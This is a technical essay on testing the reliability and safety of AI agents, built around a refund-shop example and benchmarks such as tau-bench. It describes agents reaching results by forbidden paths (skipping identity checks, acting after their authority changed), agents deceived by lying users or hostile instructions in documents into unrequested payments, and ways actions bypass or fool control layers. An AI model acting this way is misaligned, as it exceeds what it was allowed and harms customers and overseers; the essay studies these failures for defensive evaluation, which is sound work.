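The same ten runs can produce all three estimates. The agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score under the second rule for any k. It fails the third rule here only because this request deserves a refund. If a stop order were in force, refusing would be correct, and the agent would pass whether the rule required only the correct outcome or also required no violation.

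An agent can pass some tasks in real benchmarks by doing nothing. In some of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, so leaving the database unchanged counts as correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately without doing anything scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. These scores are the same for pass^k and pass@k at every k. The best agent in the original study averaged 35.2% on the airline tasks, and its pass^k score fell as k grew.

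### The right result by a forbidden path

The three refund runs that skipped the identity check end with the same database as the six clean runs. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with an annotated goal state, so their method would pass all nine runs. An agent that skipped the check every time could therefore reach a pass^k of 100%.

The customer in those three runs may well be the real account holder, in which case nobody is harmed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use an imagined airline agent to explain why skipping an identity check still matters. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without the required check. The change is correct, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this kind of problem on τ-bench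 "corrupt success" and grades the procedure as well as the outcome. In its tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, success rates did not reflect how reliable the agents were.

The grader has to examine the log to detect a forbidden step. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Java testing tool that does this. One of its test cases asks for a product's details and permits only a single direct lookup. In the recorded run, the agent searches the catalog first, then does the lookup and gives the right answer. The run passes the checks that the answer isn't empty, that the agent called only permitted tools, and that the answer matches the tool results. It fails only the check on the sequence of calls.

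An extra catalog search is hardly dangerous, and Gupta leaves it to the workflow's owner to decide whether it is acceptable. The tool has a relaxed mode that allows additional calls as long as the required ones appear in order. This mode would accept the run unless the owner had explicitly banned the search. For the refund agent, requiring one exact sequence would fail many harmless runs. A condition such as "no order lookup before an identity check" is better because it rejects the three bad runs without otherwise restricting the agent.

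The tool correctly classified all 55 test cases, including 30 with planted faults. Gupta wrote the cases so that exactly one kind of check could detect each fault, and the tests used no live model. The result shows that checking the sequence can catch faults the other checks miss, but it doesn't measure how often agents take forbidden paths.

### When the tool accepts a forbidden action

Grading the end state works better when the forbidden action leaves wrong data behind. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this case in the airline domain of τ²-bench, where the tools are "policy-permissive", meaning they carry out any well-formed call. The cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the airline's written policy forbids the cancellation. The tool returns no error, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went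 well.

The benchmark catches the mistake because it has an answer key with the correct final database. A company running the same agent has no such key, and its staff would find a normal conversation and a successful tool call in the log.

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 tasks. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error. This category also covers runs in which the agent left out a change it should have made, so 78% is not the rate of policy violations.

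They then added a small control layer made up of four gates. Each gate is a small program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate checks whether the policy permits a cancellation. The others cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

| | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
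| no gates | 29.6% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| four gates | 42.0% | 29.4% | 26.0% |

With five runs per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs. The gates raised the number of such tasks from 4 to 13. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain in the average success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected at least one call, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

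An enforcement layer can therefore raise pass^k, but even with the gates the agent failed 58% of runs. In one task, a gate kept rejecting the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five runs without finding a permitted solution. A pass^k based on completed tasks counts those runs as failures, although the gate worked as intended each time.

The gates also made mistakes. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct sequence of actions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The researchers credit almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, yet success fell by only 2 points when they removed it from a version with five gates. Its share of the improvement is therefore less well established than its perfect precision.

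### Consistency, success and severity

A pass^k score combines how often an agent succeeds with how evenly its successes are spread over the tasks. It contains no information about how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues measure these things separately, with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same results, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
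- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the customer phrases the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual results.
- Safety is how often it breaks a constraint and how serious the violations are.

They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, and from the corrected part of τ-bench's airline domain. The models span about two years, with the newest from May 2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

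For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, and so does a task with none. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

Princeton's dashboard page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* includes three agents with the same overall consistency but very different accuracy. The last column below is the unbiased estimate of pass^2, calculated from the two columns before it, accuracy (A) and outcome consistency (C). With five runs per task, the estimate is A − (5/16)(1 − C).

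| Overall consistency | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Implied pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 32.1% | 0.69 | about 22% |
| 0.76 | 59.2% | 0.65 | about 48% |
| 0.76 | 80.8% | 0.65 | about 70% |

The weakest of the three agents has the highest outcome consistency, because failing the same task every time also counts as consistent. A shop that bought the most consistent agent could therefore get one that reliably fails.

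A count of passes also doesn't show how severe an agent's violations are. On the original 50 airline tasks, Princeton HAL lists two agents with accuracies of 58.4% and 58.8%. The first broke no constraint in 94% of cases and the second in 95%. When they did break one, the average severity was 0.54 for the first agent and 0.79 for the second, on a scale where a low-severity violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. These averages come from few violations, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

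The agents most often broke the τ-bench constraint on financial accuracy, for example by refunding the wrong amount. The newest models had the fewest violations. The language model GPT-4o identified and graded the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list its reliability as a limitation.

### Should safety be part of one score?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. They leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent average. They recommend a hard constraint against any decline in the safety metrics.

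Their safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. An agent with one high-severity violation in a hundred runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. For the shop, the high-severity violation might be a $500 payment to a stranger, and the low-severity ones might be slightly wrong refunds.

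Supporters of a single score can reply that the shop has to choose one agent, and a ranking that omits safety may put the more dangerous one first. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that their overall score is incomplete and plan to look for a principled way to include safety.

Instead of taking an average, a combined score can grade each run by the third rule in the refund example, under which a run passes only if it completes the task without a violation. A good result in one run then can't offset a violation in another. Millstone and colleagues' rate of safe and useful completion works this way. However, an unnecessary refusal and a $500 payment to a stranger count as equally bad under this rule.

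*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard document that states what a bank's agent may do and how well the bank has tested it. The proposal keeps the metrics separate and sets a floor for each critical one. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no document, however good its average performance. This suits the refund agent better than any weighting, because the shop can require zero payments without approval in the test and only then compare the remaining agents by how many customers they help.

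### When the grader is wrong

Princeton HAL reports problems in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on its page for all 50 tasks and 83.1% on its page for the other 26.

Different faults distort pass^k in different ways. Take a perfect agent on a benchmark of 50 tasks, ten of which are faulty.

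| Fault in ten of the 50 tasks | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| the answer key rejects every correct solution | 80% | 80% |
| the description has two readings, and the agent picks the expected one half the time | 90% | 80% |

A wrong answer key lowers the agent's score by the same 20 points at every k, which looks like a fixed weakness in the agent. An ambiguous task description makes the score fall as k grows, so the agent appears inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all their agents but did not reliably raise consistency. This is plausible because an agent that fails a broken task every time already gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

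For safety, the worst fault in a benchmark task is an answer key that requires the agent to break the written policy. Some of τ-bench's original tasks had this fault. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking the policy in the way the key requires, so a pass^8 of 100% on it would be evidence of repeated violations.

The simulated customer affects the score too. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote the requests in a casual style with typos and abbreviations, and told the model playing the customer to write the same way. On the original airline tasks, agents kept between 77% and 100% of their accuracy. Pass^k magnifies even a small loss of accuracy. If a new customer model lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90% on every task, pass^8 falls from 66% to 43%.

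Changing the model that plays the customer can also make an agent look safer. In one task used by Reddy and colleagues, the customer lies to the agent to get a forbidden cancellation. Configurations without the gates solved the task at most once in 16 runs, while those with the gates solved it in all 16, because the cancellation gate checks the database instead of relying on what the customer says. If a new customer model didn't tell the lie, an agent without gates might pass every time. Its pass^k would rise even though it was as easy to deceive as before.

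### When to repeat a test of the control layer

A deterministic rule either always passes or always fails on a given input, so its pass^k for that input is 0% or 100% at every k, and additional runs should use new inputs. For example, Reddy and colleagues wrote gates for an online shop whose tools already enforce most of the rules. One gate had a coding error that blocked corrected calls after a first rejection. This error probably explains most of a small drop in success, from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. A single test that submitted a bad call and then a corrected one would have exposed it.

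Their gates also let a call through if the gate crashes. They chose this so that bugs in a gate would not block legitimate calls, but it breaks the shop's rule that any error means denial. A thousand ordinary refunds would not reveal this, because the test needs an input that crashes the gate.

A classifier or a language model inside the layer does need repeated trials, because it may give different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero. Suppose a model checks the agent's messages and blocks a particular misleading message with probability 90%. One test will most likely show a block. But if the agent sends the message five times and the checks are independent, it gets through at least once with probability

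1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

The shop needs to know how likely the model is to block every attempt, and pass^k measures this here because a block counts as a pass. For eight attempts, the probability is 43%.

Repetition can't show whether the model's judgment is right. A model that applies the refund policy incorrectly may approve the same misleading message a hundred times in a row. Gupta recommends comparing a model judge with labels from independent people, repeating the assessment of borderline cases, and marking a timeout or an unreadable answer as "unassessed" instead of counting it as a pass. Conversely, if the judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of clean runs, a perfectly safe agent gets a pass^8 of only 85%.

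When a control layer combines deterministic rules with a model, the tester can test them separately. In Microsoft's ACS, for example, a model can label a message before a fixed policy decides what to do with it. The tester can give the policy each possible label directly and test it once per case, then run the model many times on many messages. Even if every rule in the layer is deterministic, the tester still needs to run trials of the whole agent, because the agent's response to a denial varies.

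### Attempted violations and blocked violations

If no forbidden payment went out during a test, either the agent never tried to make one or the control layer stopped it. Hsu and colleagues propose reporting "attempted and blocked prohibited actions (interception rates)". They give no formula or measured values, but the natural definition is the share of prohibited attempts that the controls block.

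Suppose the shop tests two agents in 1,000 independent trials each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| trials with a prohibited attempt | 0 | 100 |
| attempts the layer blocked | none to block | 100 of 100 |
| prohibited payments | 0 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on the attempt rate | 0.3% | about 12% |
| 95% upper limit on the share of attempts that get through | no evidence | 3% |

If a pass means that no prohibited payment went out, both agents have a pass^k of 100%. Without the layer, though, A will rarely or never make a prohibited payment, while B will make one in about a tenth of its runs. A's trials never tested the layer. B's did, but the 3% limit holds only if the hundred attempts were varied. If they were all the same $600 refund, a deterministic rule would treat them all the same way, so they would count as one test.

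Graders differ on whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. In the examples from Hsu and colleagues, an agent that reviews financial crime alerts must not even attempt a prohibited regulatory filing during the test. Rabanser and colleagues told their judge on GAIA not to report harmful code that a sandbox had blocked before it ran. Agent B would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The first rule is better for deciding how much to trust the model, and the second is better for recording what the whole system did.

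In the airline experiment, the gates rejected at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o mini and in 43 of 250 with the stronger GPT-5.2. These counts only roughly indicate how often agents attempt calls that should be blocked, because some of the rejections were mistaken. With GPT-5.2, the gates raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they haven't repeated it.

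A layer can also easily get a high interception rate by blocking everything, so the shop needs to know how many legitimate calls it blocks. If the tester counts attempts from the layer's own log, the count will miss any refund sent through a tool that the layer doesn't check, and the interception rate can still be 100%. The tester has to count the payments that reach the mock payment service and compare them with the log.

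## Why can a system that passes its conformance tests still cause harm?

A control layer conforms if it returns the verdict its specification requires for the information it receives. Harm can still follow if the specification or the information is wrong, or if an action never reaches the layer. Millstone and colleagues' control layer, OBPE, is a useful example because its code had passed its conformance tests before the benchmark began, and the team published the failures that remained.

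### What remained after one layer passed

The benchmark has 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios. Millstone and colleagues combined four models with different prompts and controls to get 17 configurations. They planned to run every task three times in each configuration, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, both sets of agents have a prompt with six rules on handling data, and one set also has OBPE.

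| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| an exact protected value in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| a forbidden change in the backend | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| the agent fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules alone reduced the share of final answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in about half of the trials with or without the rules, so the agents had often received the data and left it out of the answer.

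The security failure rates in the table differ by 57.4 points. That difference gives more weight to larger groups of tasks, which range from a single task (23 of the 35 groups) to 12. When every group counts equally, the reduction is 41.2 points, with a 95% interval from 27.7 to 54.9. If every trial with no recorded outcome had counted against OBPE, the reduction would still have been 33.8 points. With the same equal weighting, the 21.8-point gain in safe and useful completion reported earlier becomes 19.1 points under a second judge model.

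The drop in fulfilled requests partly reflects the choice of tasks, which concentrate on situations where the policy should intervene. In 12 of the 71, the correct response is to deny or hold the request that the judge looks for, so OBPE scored zero on them. It scored 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the policy should alter the request or the response, and 90.0% on the five where it should change nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

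Two of the trials with OBPE in the main comparison still ended in a security failure. In both, the agent worked out a value from related information that the policy let it see. These are two of the four reconstructed values mentioned earlier, and the other two came from agents without the prompt rules. In a separate trial, an agent learned something about a hidden field from the results of several queries, each of which the policy allowed. The automatic check recorded no failure because the agent never stated an exact value. One judge model classified the answer as a disclosure, and the other classified it only as revealing that protected data existed. The 0.2% figure therefore includes only failures that the automatic check can detect.

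OBPE met its specification in all five of these trials. It guarantees that a removed value stays out of one response, which is weaker than noninterference.

The query fault in the mock backend, described earlier, is a different kind of gap. The conformance claim doesn't cover that path, so a tester who looked only at the conformance results would not have known about it. Leaving out the 116 affected trials changes the security reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

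### Six assumptions

The refund shop's layer protects the shop only while certain assumptions hold. In each case below, one assumption fails and the shop or a customer is harmed, even though the layer follows its specification.

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The policy expresses what the shop wants. | Someone types $5,000 instead of $500 as the session limit, and the layer allows $900 in refunds. |
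| Every relevant action passes through the layer. | A new store-credit tool pays customers without consulting the layer. |
| The layer receives a correct description of the action. | The software that prepares the request reads 140 dollars as 140 cents, so a $140 refund needs no approval. |
| The recorded state is current. | A colleague has already refunded the order by phone, but the agent's copy of the order doesn't show it. |
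| Actions that are harmless one by one are harmless together. | The agent may read bank details and may email suppliers, and it emails a supplier a customer's bank details. |
| The model, tools and users are still like those in the tests. | The payment service stops recognizing repeated instructions, and retries become second payments. |

### When the policy is wrong

Before a program can enforce a written policy, someone has to turn it into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model for this and measured the errors. Its compiler extracts candidate rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, then checks them against the list of tools and the arguments each tool accepts. The check found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%).

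One defect came from an instruction to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could not function. A layer that enforced these rules exactly as written would pass any conformance test based on them.

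Structural checks can't detect a rule that runs but misstates the policy. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without a control layer. In the runs where that agent had succeeded, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

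Replay can reveal a rule that blocks too much, because the blocked calls are in the recordings. It is less useful for finding a missing rule. With the compiled rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two policy clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Another 13 occurred because the compiler had not attached a confirmation rule to the tool for changing a customer's address.

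Yu and colleagues measured these rates against a second set of rules, written by hand. On the recorded airline conversations, the compiled rules refused 228 calls, and the handwritten rules refused all of them too. Some of these refusals were wrong. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but permits an upgrade to a better cabin. Both sets of rules refused both changes, because they applied the restriction to every use of the tool that makes them. The researchers found the error only when they had another model judge a sample of the refusals and compared its answers with the recorded facts, which revealed four false refusals in the sample.

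Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness." Their system, which decides whether an agent may use a tool for a given task, classified all 20 of their runtime scenarios correctly. But they had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they take the result as evidence that the code matches the intended rules, not that the rules are complete. They recommend testing completeness with scenarios written by independent authors.

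Automated analysis can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but as Millstone and colleagues point out, it can't determine whether a valid rule is the one the organization wanted. A session limit of $5,000 can pass this analysis even if the organization wanted $500, so someone who knows the intended limit has to read the rule.

### An action that never reaches the layer

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a bank's support agent that was required to have verified authorization before reading or changing the data of any customer or account in a sensitive risk tier, such as "VIP". A deterministic, tested gate on the server enforced this correctly for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services, which shipped later, never called it.

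More tests of the gate would not have found the gap, because the gate's code was correct. Microsoft found it with its evaluation tool, ASSERT. The test conversations were based on the general requirement, which doesn't mention deposits, so they also covered loans and brokerage records.

On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases. A more defensive prompt reduced this to 6%, and a single ACS rule covering all the services reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions refused anything it should have allowed. The drop from 8% to 6% is a change from about six violations to four, which could easily be chance. The prompts were synthetic, and even if they had been a random sample of real requests, the zero-failure bound for 72 clean cases would only put the violation rate below about 4%. Microsoft ran the study on its own demonstration agent to show how its own tools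 work, and it says the results don't indicate how common the problem is in production. The study is better evidence that this kind of gap can exist alongside a correct gate than of how well the new rule works.

The new rule reads a field called `risk_tier` from the result of a tool call, and the published code treats a missing field as "standard", which is not sensitive. The rule also applies only to tools on a named list. A fifth service that left out the field, or a new tool missing from the list, would reopen the gap.

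A shop can rely less on such lists by controlling who can act. In OBPE, the backend credential stays behind the layer, so the agent has no key to use on another route. Millstone and colleagues add that hiding a tool from the agent's menu is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it. For refunds, the shop would give the payment service's password only to the host that enforces the verdicts. The store-credit tool would then fail until someone connected it properly. This arrangement depends on no other program having the password, which a person can check.

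### Wrong descriptions and stale records

A refund policy refers to orders and amounts, while a tool call is structured text in whatever format the tool's developer chose. Millstone and colleagues call the component that translates between the two a "connector". If the connector leaves out a field, no policy can restrict that field. If it wrongly marks a field as safe to drop from an update, the layer may drop that field to make the update safer and thereby change what the update means.

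Connectors are hard to write partly because many tools don't describe their own output. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write the description and keep it accurate as the tool changes. Millstone and colleagues recommend treating these descriptions as part of the security system, with named owners and a review whenever a field or its meaning changes.

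Sometimes the structured data has no field for the fact that matters. In a second test by Microsoft, users pressured the bank's agent by claiming authority they had not proved. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and nothing in the structured data distinguished them from legitimate ones. On 120 new cases, a stricter prompt and a classifier each reduced violations to 0%, but the stricter prompt handled 47% of the permitted cases wrongly, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent.

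Even a correct description can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a data snapshot marked as valid and prepares to promote it, but another program updates the record first. The update may be a routine audit note, which leaves the snapshot fit for promotion, or it may record a failed validation. Either update changes the record's version number, so a layer that compares version numbers blocks the promotion in both cases. A layer that checks the facts behind the decision blocks it only if the validation failed.

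For the refund agent, a new note on order 1042 shouldn't cancel an approval, but an earlier refund on the same order should. Checking the facts blocks less legitimate work than comparing versions, but it depends on a complete list of the facts that matter. If the shop isn't sure what could invalidate an approval, the cruder version comparison is safer because it needs no such list.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 17 security advisories for such faults, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the effect the agent produced, although nothing had changed in the meantime. The host that accepted an approval for $101 as permission to pay $102 had this fault. In the other five, the facts behind the approval had changed, but the approval remained in force. We can't tell from 17 advisories how common either fault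 is.

The same work tested whether models reliably detect a change in their authority. Five models received the authorization rule in their prompt. When they also received timely notice that their authority had changed, three avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, and the notice helped the other two less. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by reading a record. The authorization check therefore belongs in the code that commits the action.

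### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Ravindran and Deochake study a workflow that uses two tools. The first retrieves records from a database, and the second updates a project on GitHub, an outside service for software development. Each tool and each call is acceptable by itself, but using the tools in that order can send private records outside the company. Ravindran and Deochake's system therefore has rules about sequences, such as one that blocks external communication after access to sensitive data.

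To measure what these rules contribute, they removed the rules from one version of the system. That version still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it now wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. A test suite of only single calls would have given both versions a perfect score.

The stateful tests described earlier can generate such sequences, but they report a fault only if some invariant forbids the combination. For example, the shop's $500 limit applies to one session, so a customer who opens ten sessions can receive $5,000 in refunds of $100 or less without any approval, and every session satisfies all four rules. A monthly limit per customer would catch this, but the host would have to keep a longer history. Ravindran and Deochake tested only short workflows and left longer chains, delayed effects and information that passes through several intermediate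 files for future work.

Rules can also conflict with each other. Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that each pass their structural checks, but each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Together they stop the agent permanently, which is safe in the narrow sense but leaves the customer without a refund.

### Changes after testing

The bank's gap arose because the bank added services after the deposit gate was finished. The gate's coverage shrank without any change to its code, so a conformance suite that developers run only when that code changes would not have run.

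Changing the model can also change the results. Yu and colleagues ran the same compiled airline rules with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B. Without the rules, 86.9% of its state-changing calls broke the policy, compared with 66.3% for the first model. With the rules, the rates fell to 7.1% and 2.6%. A violation rate measured with one model is therefore not a good estimate for the other. The 7.1% is imprecise, because the second model completed only 28 state-changing calls with the rules in force, two of which were violations.

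Some agents change by themselves, storing lessons from earlier runs and using them in later ones. Huo and colleagues warn that these lessons can be wrong or contradict each other, and that the agent's behavior may drift away from what the organization intended. They consider it an open question how to verify that a growing collection of learned skills still respects the safety invariants. A control layer outside the agent keeps enforcing its rules as the agent changes, which is a good reason to have one, but the measured success rate applies only to the agent as it was during the test.

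People also adapt. Suppose a supervisor receives ten approval requests a day during testing and reads each one. After launch there are 300 a day, and the supervisor starts approving them within seconds. Every payment above $100 still has a matching approval, so all the invariants hold, but the approvals have lost most of their value. Millstone and colleagues mention this risk and suggest reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises.

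### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A benchmark estimates how often a system fails on tasks like those in the benchmark. An adversary chooses which tasks the system faces, so the estimate may not apply.

Let w(x) be the share of ordinary requests that are of type x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on such a request. A random sample of requests estimates the average failure rate,

Σ w(x) f(x), summed over all types x.

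If an adversary can find the type with the highest failure rate f(x), the system will fail at that rate during the attack. The average failure rate is a poor guide to this maximum, because a type that hardly ever occurs in ordinary traffic barely affects the average.

Suppose the refund layer has a deterministic fault that one ordinary request in 100,000 triggers. A thousand random trials would miss it 99% of the time, and testers would then correctly conclude that the failure rate for ordinary customers is below 0.3%. But someone who discovers the request can send it fifty times, and the layer will fail every time. Running more ordinary trials does little to reduce this risk. Adversaries also learn from failed attempts, so their attempts are not independent and their probability of success is not fixed.

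Testing with a simulated attacker is therefore worthwhile, but its results apply only to that attacker. On 20 of the OBPE tasks, another language model played the attacker and could change its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE (74.9%) and in 2 of 227 with it (0.9%). The 22 missing runs wouldn't change this large difference unless their results were very lopsided. The attacker didn't know the policy and didn't look for weaknesses in the connector, so a more skilled or better-informed attacker could cause failures in more than 0.9% of runs with OBPE.

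A test can also miss harm because of how it defines a successful attack. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent on tasks in which documents contained hostile instructions. Their rules blocked every call directed at the attacker's account, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks in 288 runs. In eight of those runs, however, the account holder lost money because the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone the account had paid before. The rules allowed payments to previous payees, and the benchmark didn't count these payments as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

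A claim about every input is still true when an adversary chooses the inputs. The check that a refund is above $100 compares two numbers, and the wording of the conversation can't affect that comparison. If the layer holds every unapproved refund above $100, it also holds those an adversary arranges. The adversary then has to find a failed assumption, such as a route around the layer or a field that the connector misreads. The six assumptions therefore need their own evidence, and a low failure rate on ordinary tasks can't replace it.

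### What a proof adds

Because a proof covers every case in its mathematical model, it also covers inputs that an adversary might find and no tester would think of. For a system under attack, this is its main advantage over any number of trials. It holds only under its conditions, though. The five conditions behind the propositions of Millstone and colleagues are that:

- the platform fixes the agent's identity, and every complete request and response passes through the layer;
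- the layer denies any call that no permit rule matches, and the policy inputs stay fixed while two plans are compared;
- each processing stage works as it does in the model, so that a combined query really satisfies both the agent's conditions and the policy's;
- the connector is right about which fields are safe to drop and in which direction a limit becomes stricter;
- the stored state is trustworthy, and a held call sends nothing to the backend.

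The fault in the mock backend violated the condition on combined queries, so the propositions, though still true, didn't apply to those 116 trials. None of the conditions concerns whether the policy is wise, since the proof takes the policy as given.

Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs have a similar limit. One of them shows that whole sequences of actions are safe if each action passes through the gate and takes effect in a single indivisible step. A change inside one database can meet this condition, but a payment through an outside bank usually can't, because the host may crash after making the payment but before recording it.

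Proving properties of policy code helps catch programming errors, but not mistakes in choosing what to prove. VeriGuard, for example, generates policy code and verifies it against a formal contract before use. That contract has to be derived from the written policy, and a mistake in that step leads to a correct proof of the wrong property. During operation, a language model also translates the agent's data into the arguments the policy code expects. The verification doesn't cover this translation, so the guarantee still depends on the code receiving correct descriptions.

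### The case for conformance evidence

Conformance tests are still useful, for both practical and logical reasons, even though so much can go wrong outside what they cover.

A failed conformance test shows which requirement was broken and usually which component broke it. If a test submits a $102 payment on an approval for $101 and the payment goes through, the programmer knows to check the approval lookup. A failed trial of a whole agent gives much less guidance. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step responsible.

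The tests are also fast enough to repeat after every change. Yu and colleagues' gate takes about 3 microseconds per decision, so checking 1,801 recorded calls takes around five milliseconds. A benchmark of the whole agent needs thousands of model calls, and its results vary between runs. A team will run the fast test many times a day and the slow one perhaps before a release, so faults that both can detect will usually show up in the fast test first.

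A thousand clean trials of the refund agent can bound how often unapproved refunds occur with a particular mix of customers, but they can't support the claim that no customer, however unusual or hostile, can obtain one. Boundary tests, stateful tests and a small exhaustive model can together support a claim of that form for a named part of the code, under stated assumptions. Although narrow, such a claim remains useful when the model or the customers change.

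A narrow claim can mislead a buyer who reads "conformant" as "safe". A safety case is one remedy. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, which makes missing evidence easier to notice. The core of the shop's safety case for refunds might look like this:

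| Claim | Evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The rules express what the shop wants. | Finance and support staff judge example cases written by someone who hasn't seen the rules; the shop replays the rules over old conversations. | after a policy change or an unexpected complaint |
| Every payment passes through the layer. | Only the host has the payment password; staff compare the bank's list of payments with the layer's log. | whenever the shop adds a tool or service |
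| The layer receives the right order and amount. | Tests run the connector against the payment service's own test system. | after an update to the payment service |
| The layer and host enforce the rules. | Conformance and stateful tests pass, and they detect planted faults. | after every code change |
| The records are current when the money leaves. | Tests change the order between the check and the payment. | after a change to the order database |
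| No permitted sequence causes serious harm. | Reviewers look for harmful combinations, and the tests include an invariant against each one they find. | whenever the agent gains a new permission |
| Staff notice failures and can stop them. | Staff practice issuing a stop order and track how long supervisors spend on approvals. | at regular intervals |

The shop can't average the strength of the evidence for these claims. For Microsoft's bank agent, the deposit gate would have supplied good evidence that the code enforced the rule, but there would have been no evidence that the other services used the gate. Better evidence about the code would not have made up for that gap.

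Huo and colleagues offer a checklist for the operational evidence. Before launch, the organization should run complete workflows in a copy of the production environment, decide which actions a person must review in advance, and prepare a way to roll back. After launch, it should set automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, have experts read a regular sample of the logs, and match users' complaints with the recorded runs. The practice run should measure how long a stop order takes to reach the host, because an order that takes two hours could still satisfy every invariant in the test log.

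How much evidence each claim needs is still a matter of judgment. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are adequate. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests dealt with requirements such as security, performance and resilience. A typical project would therefore still have to collect most of the evidence in such a table.
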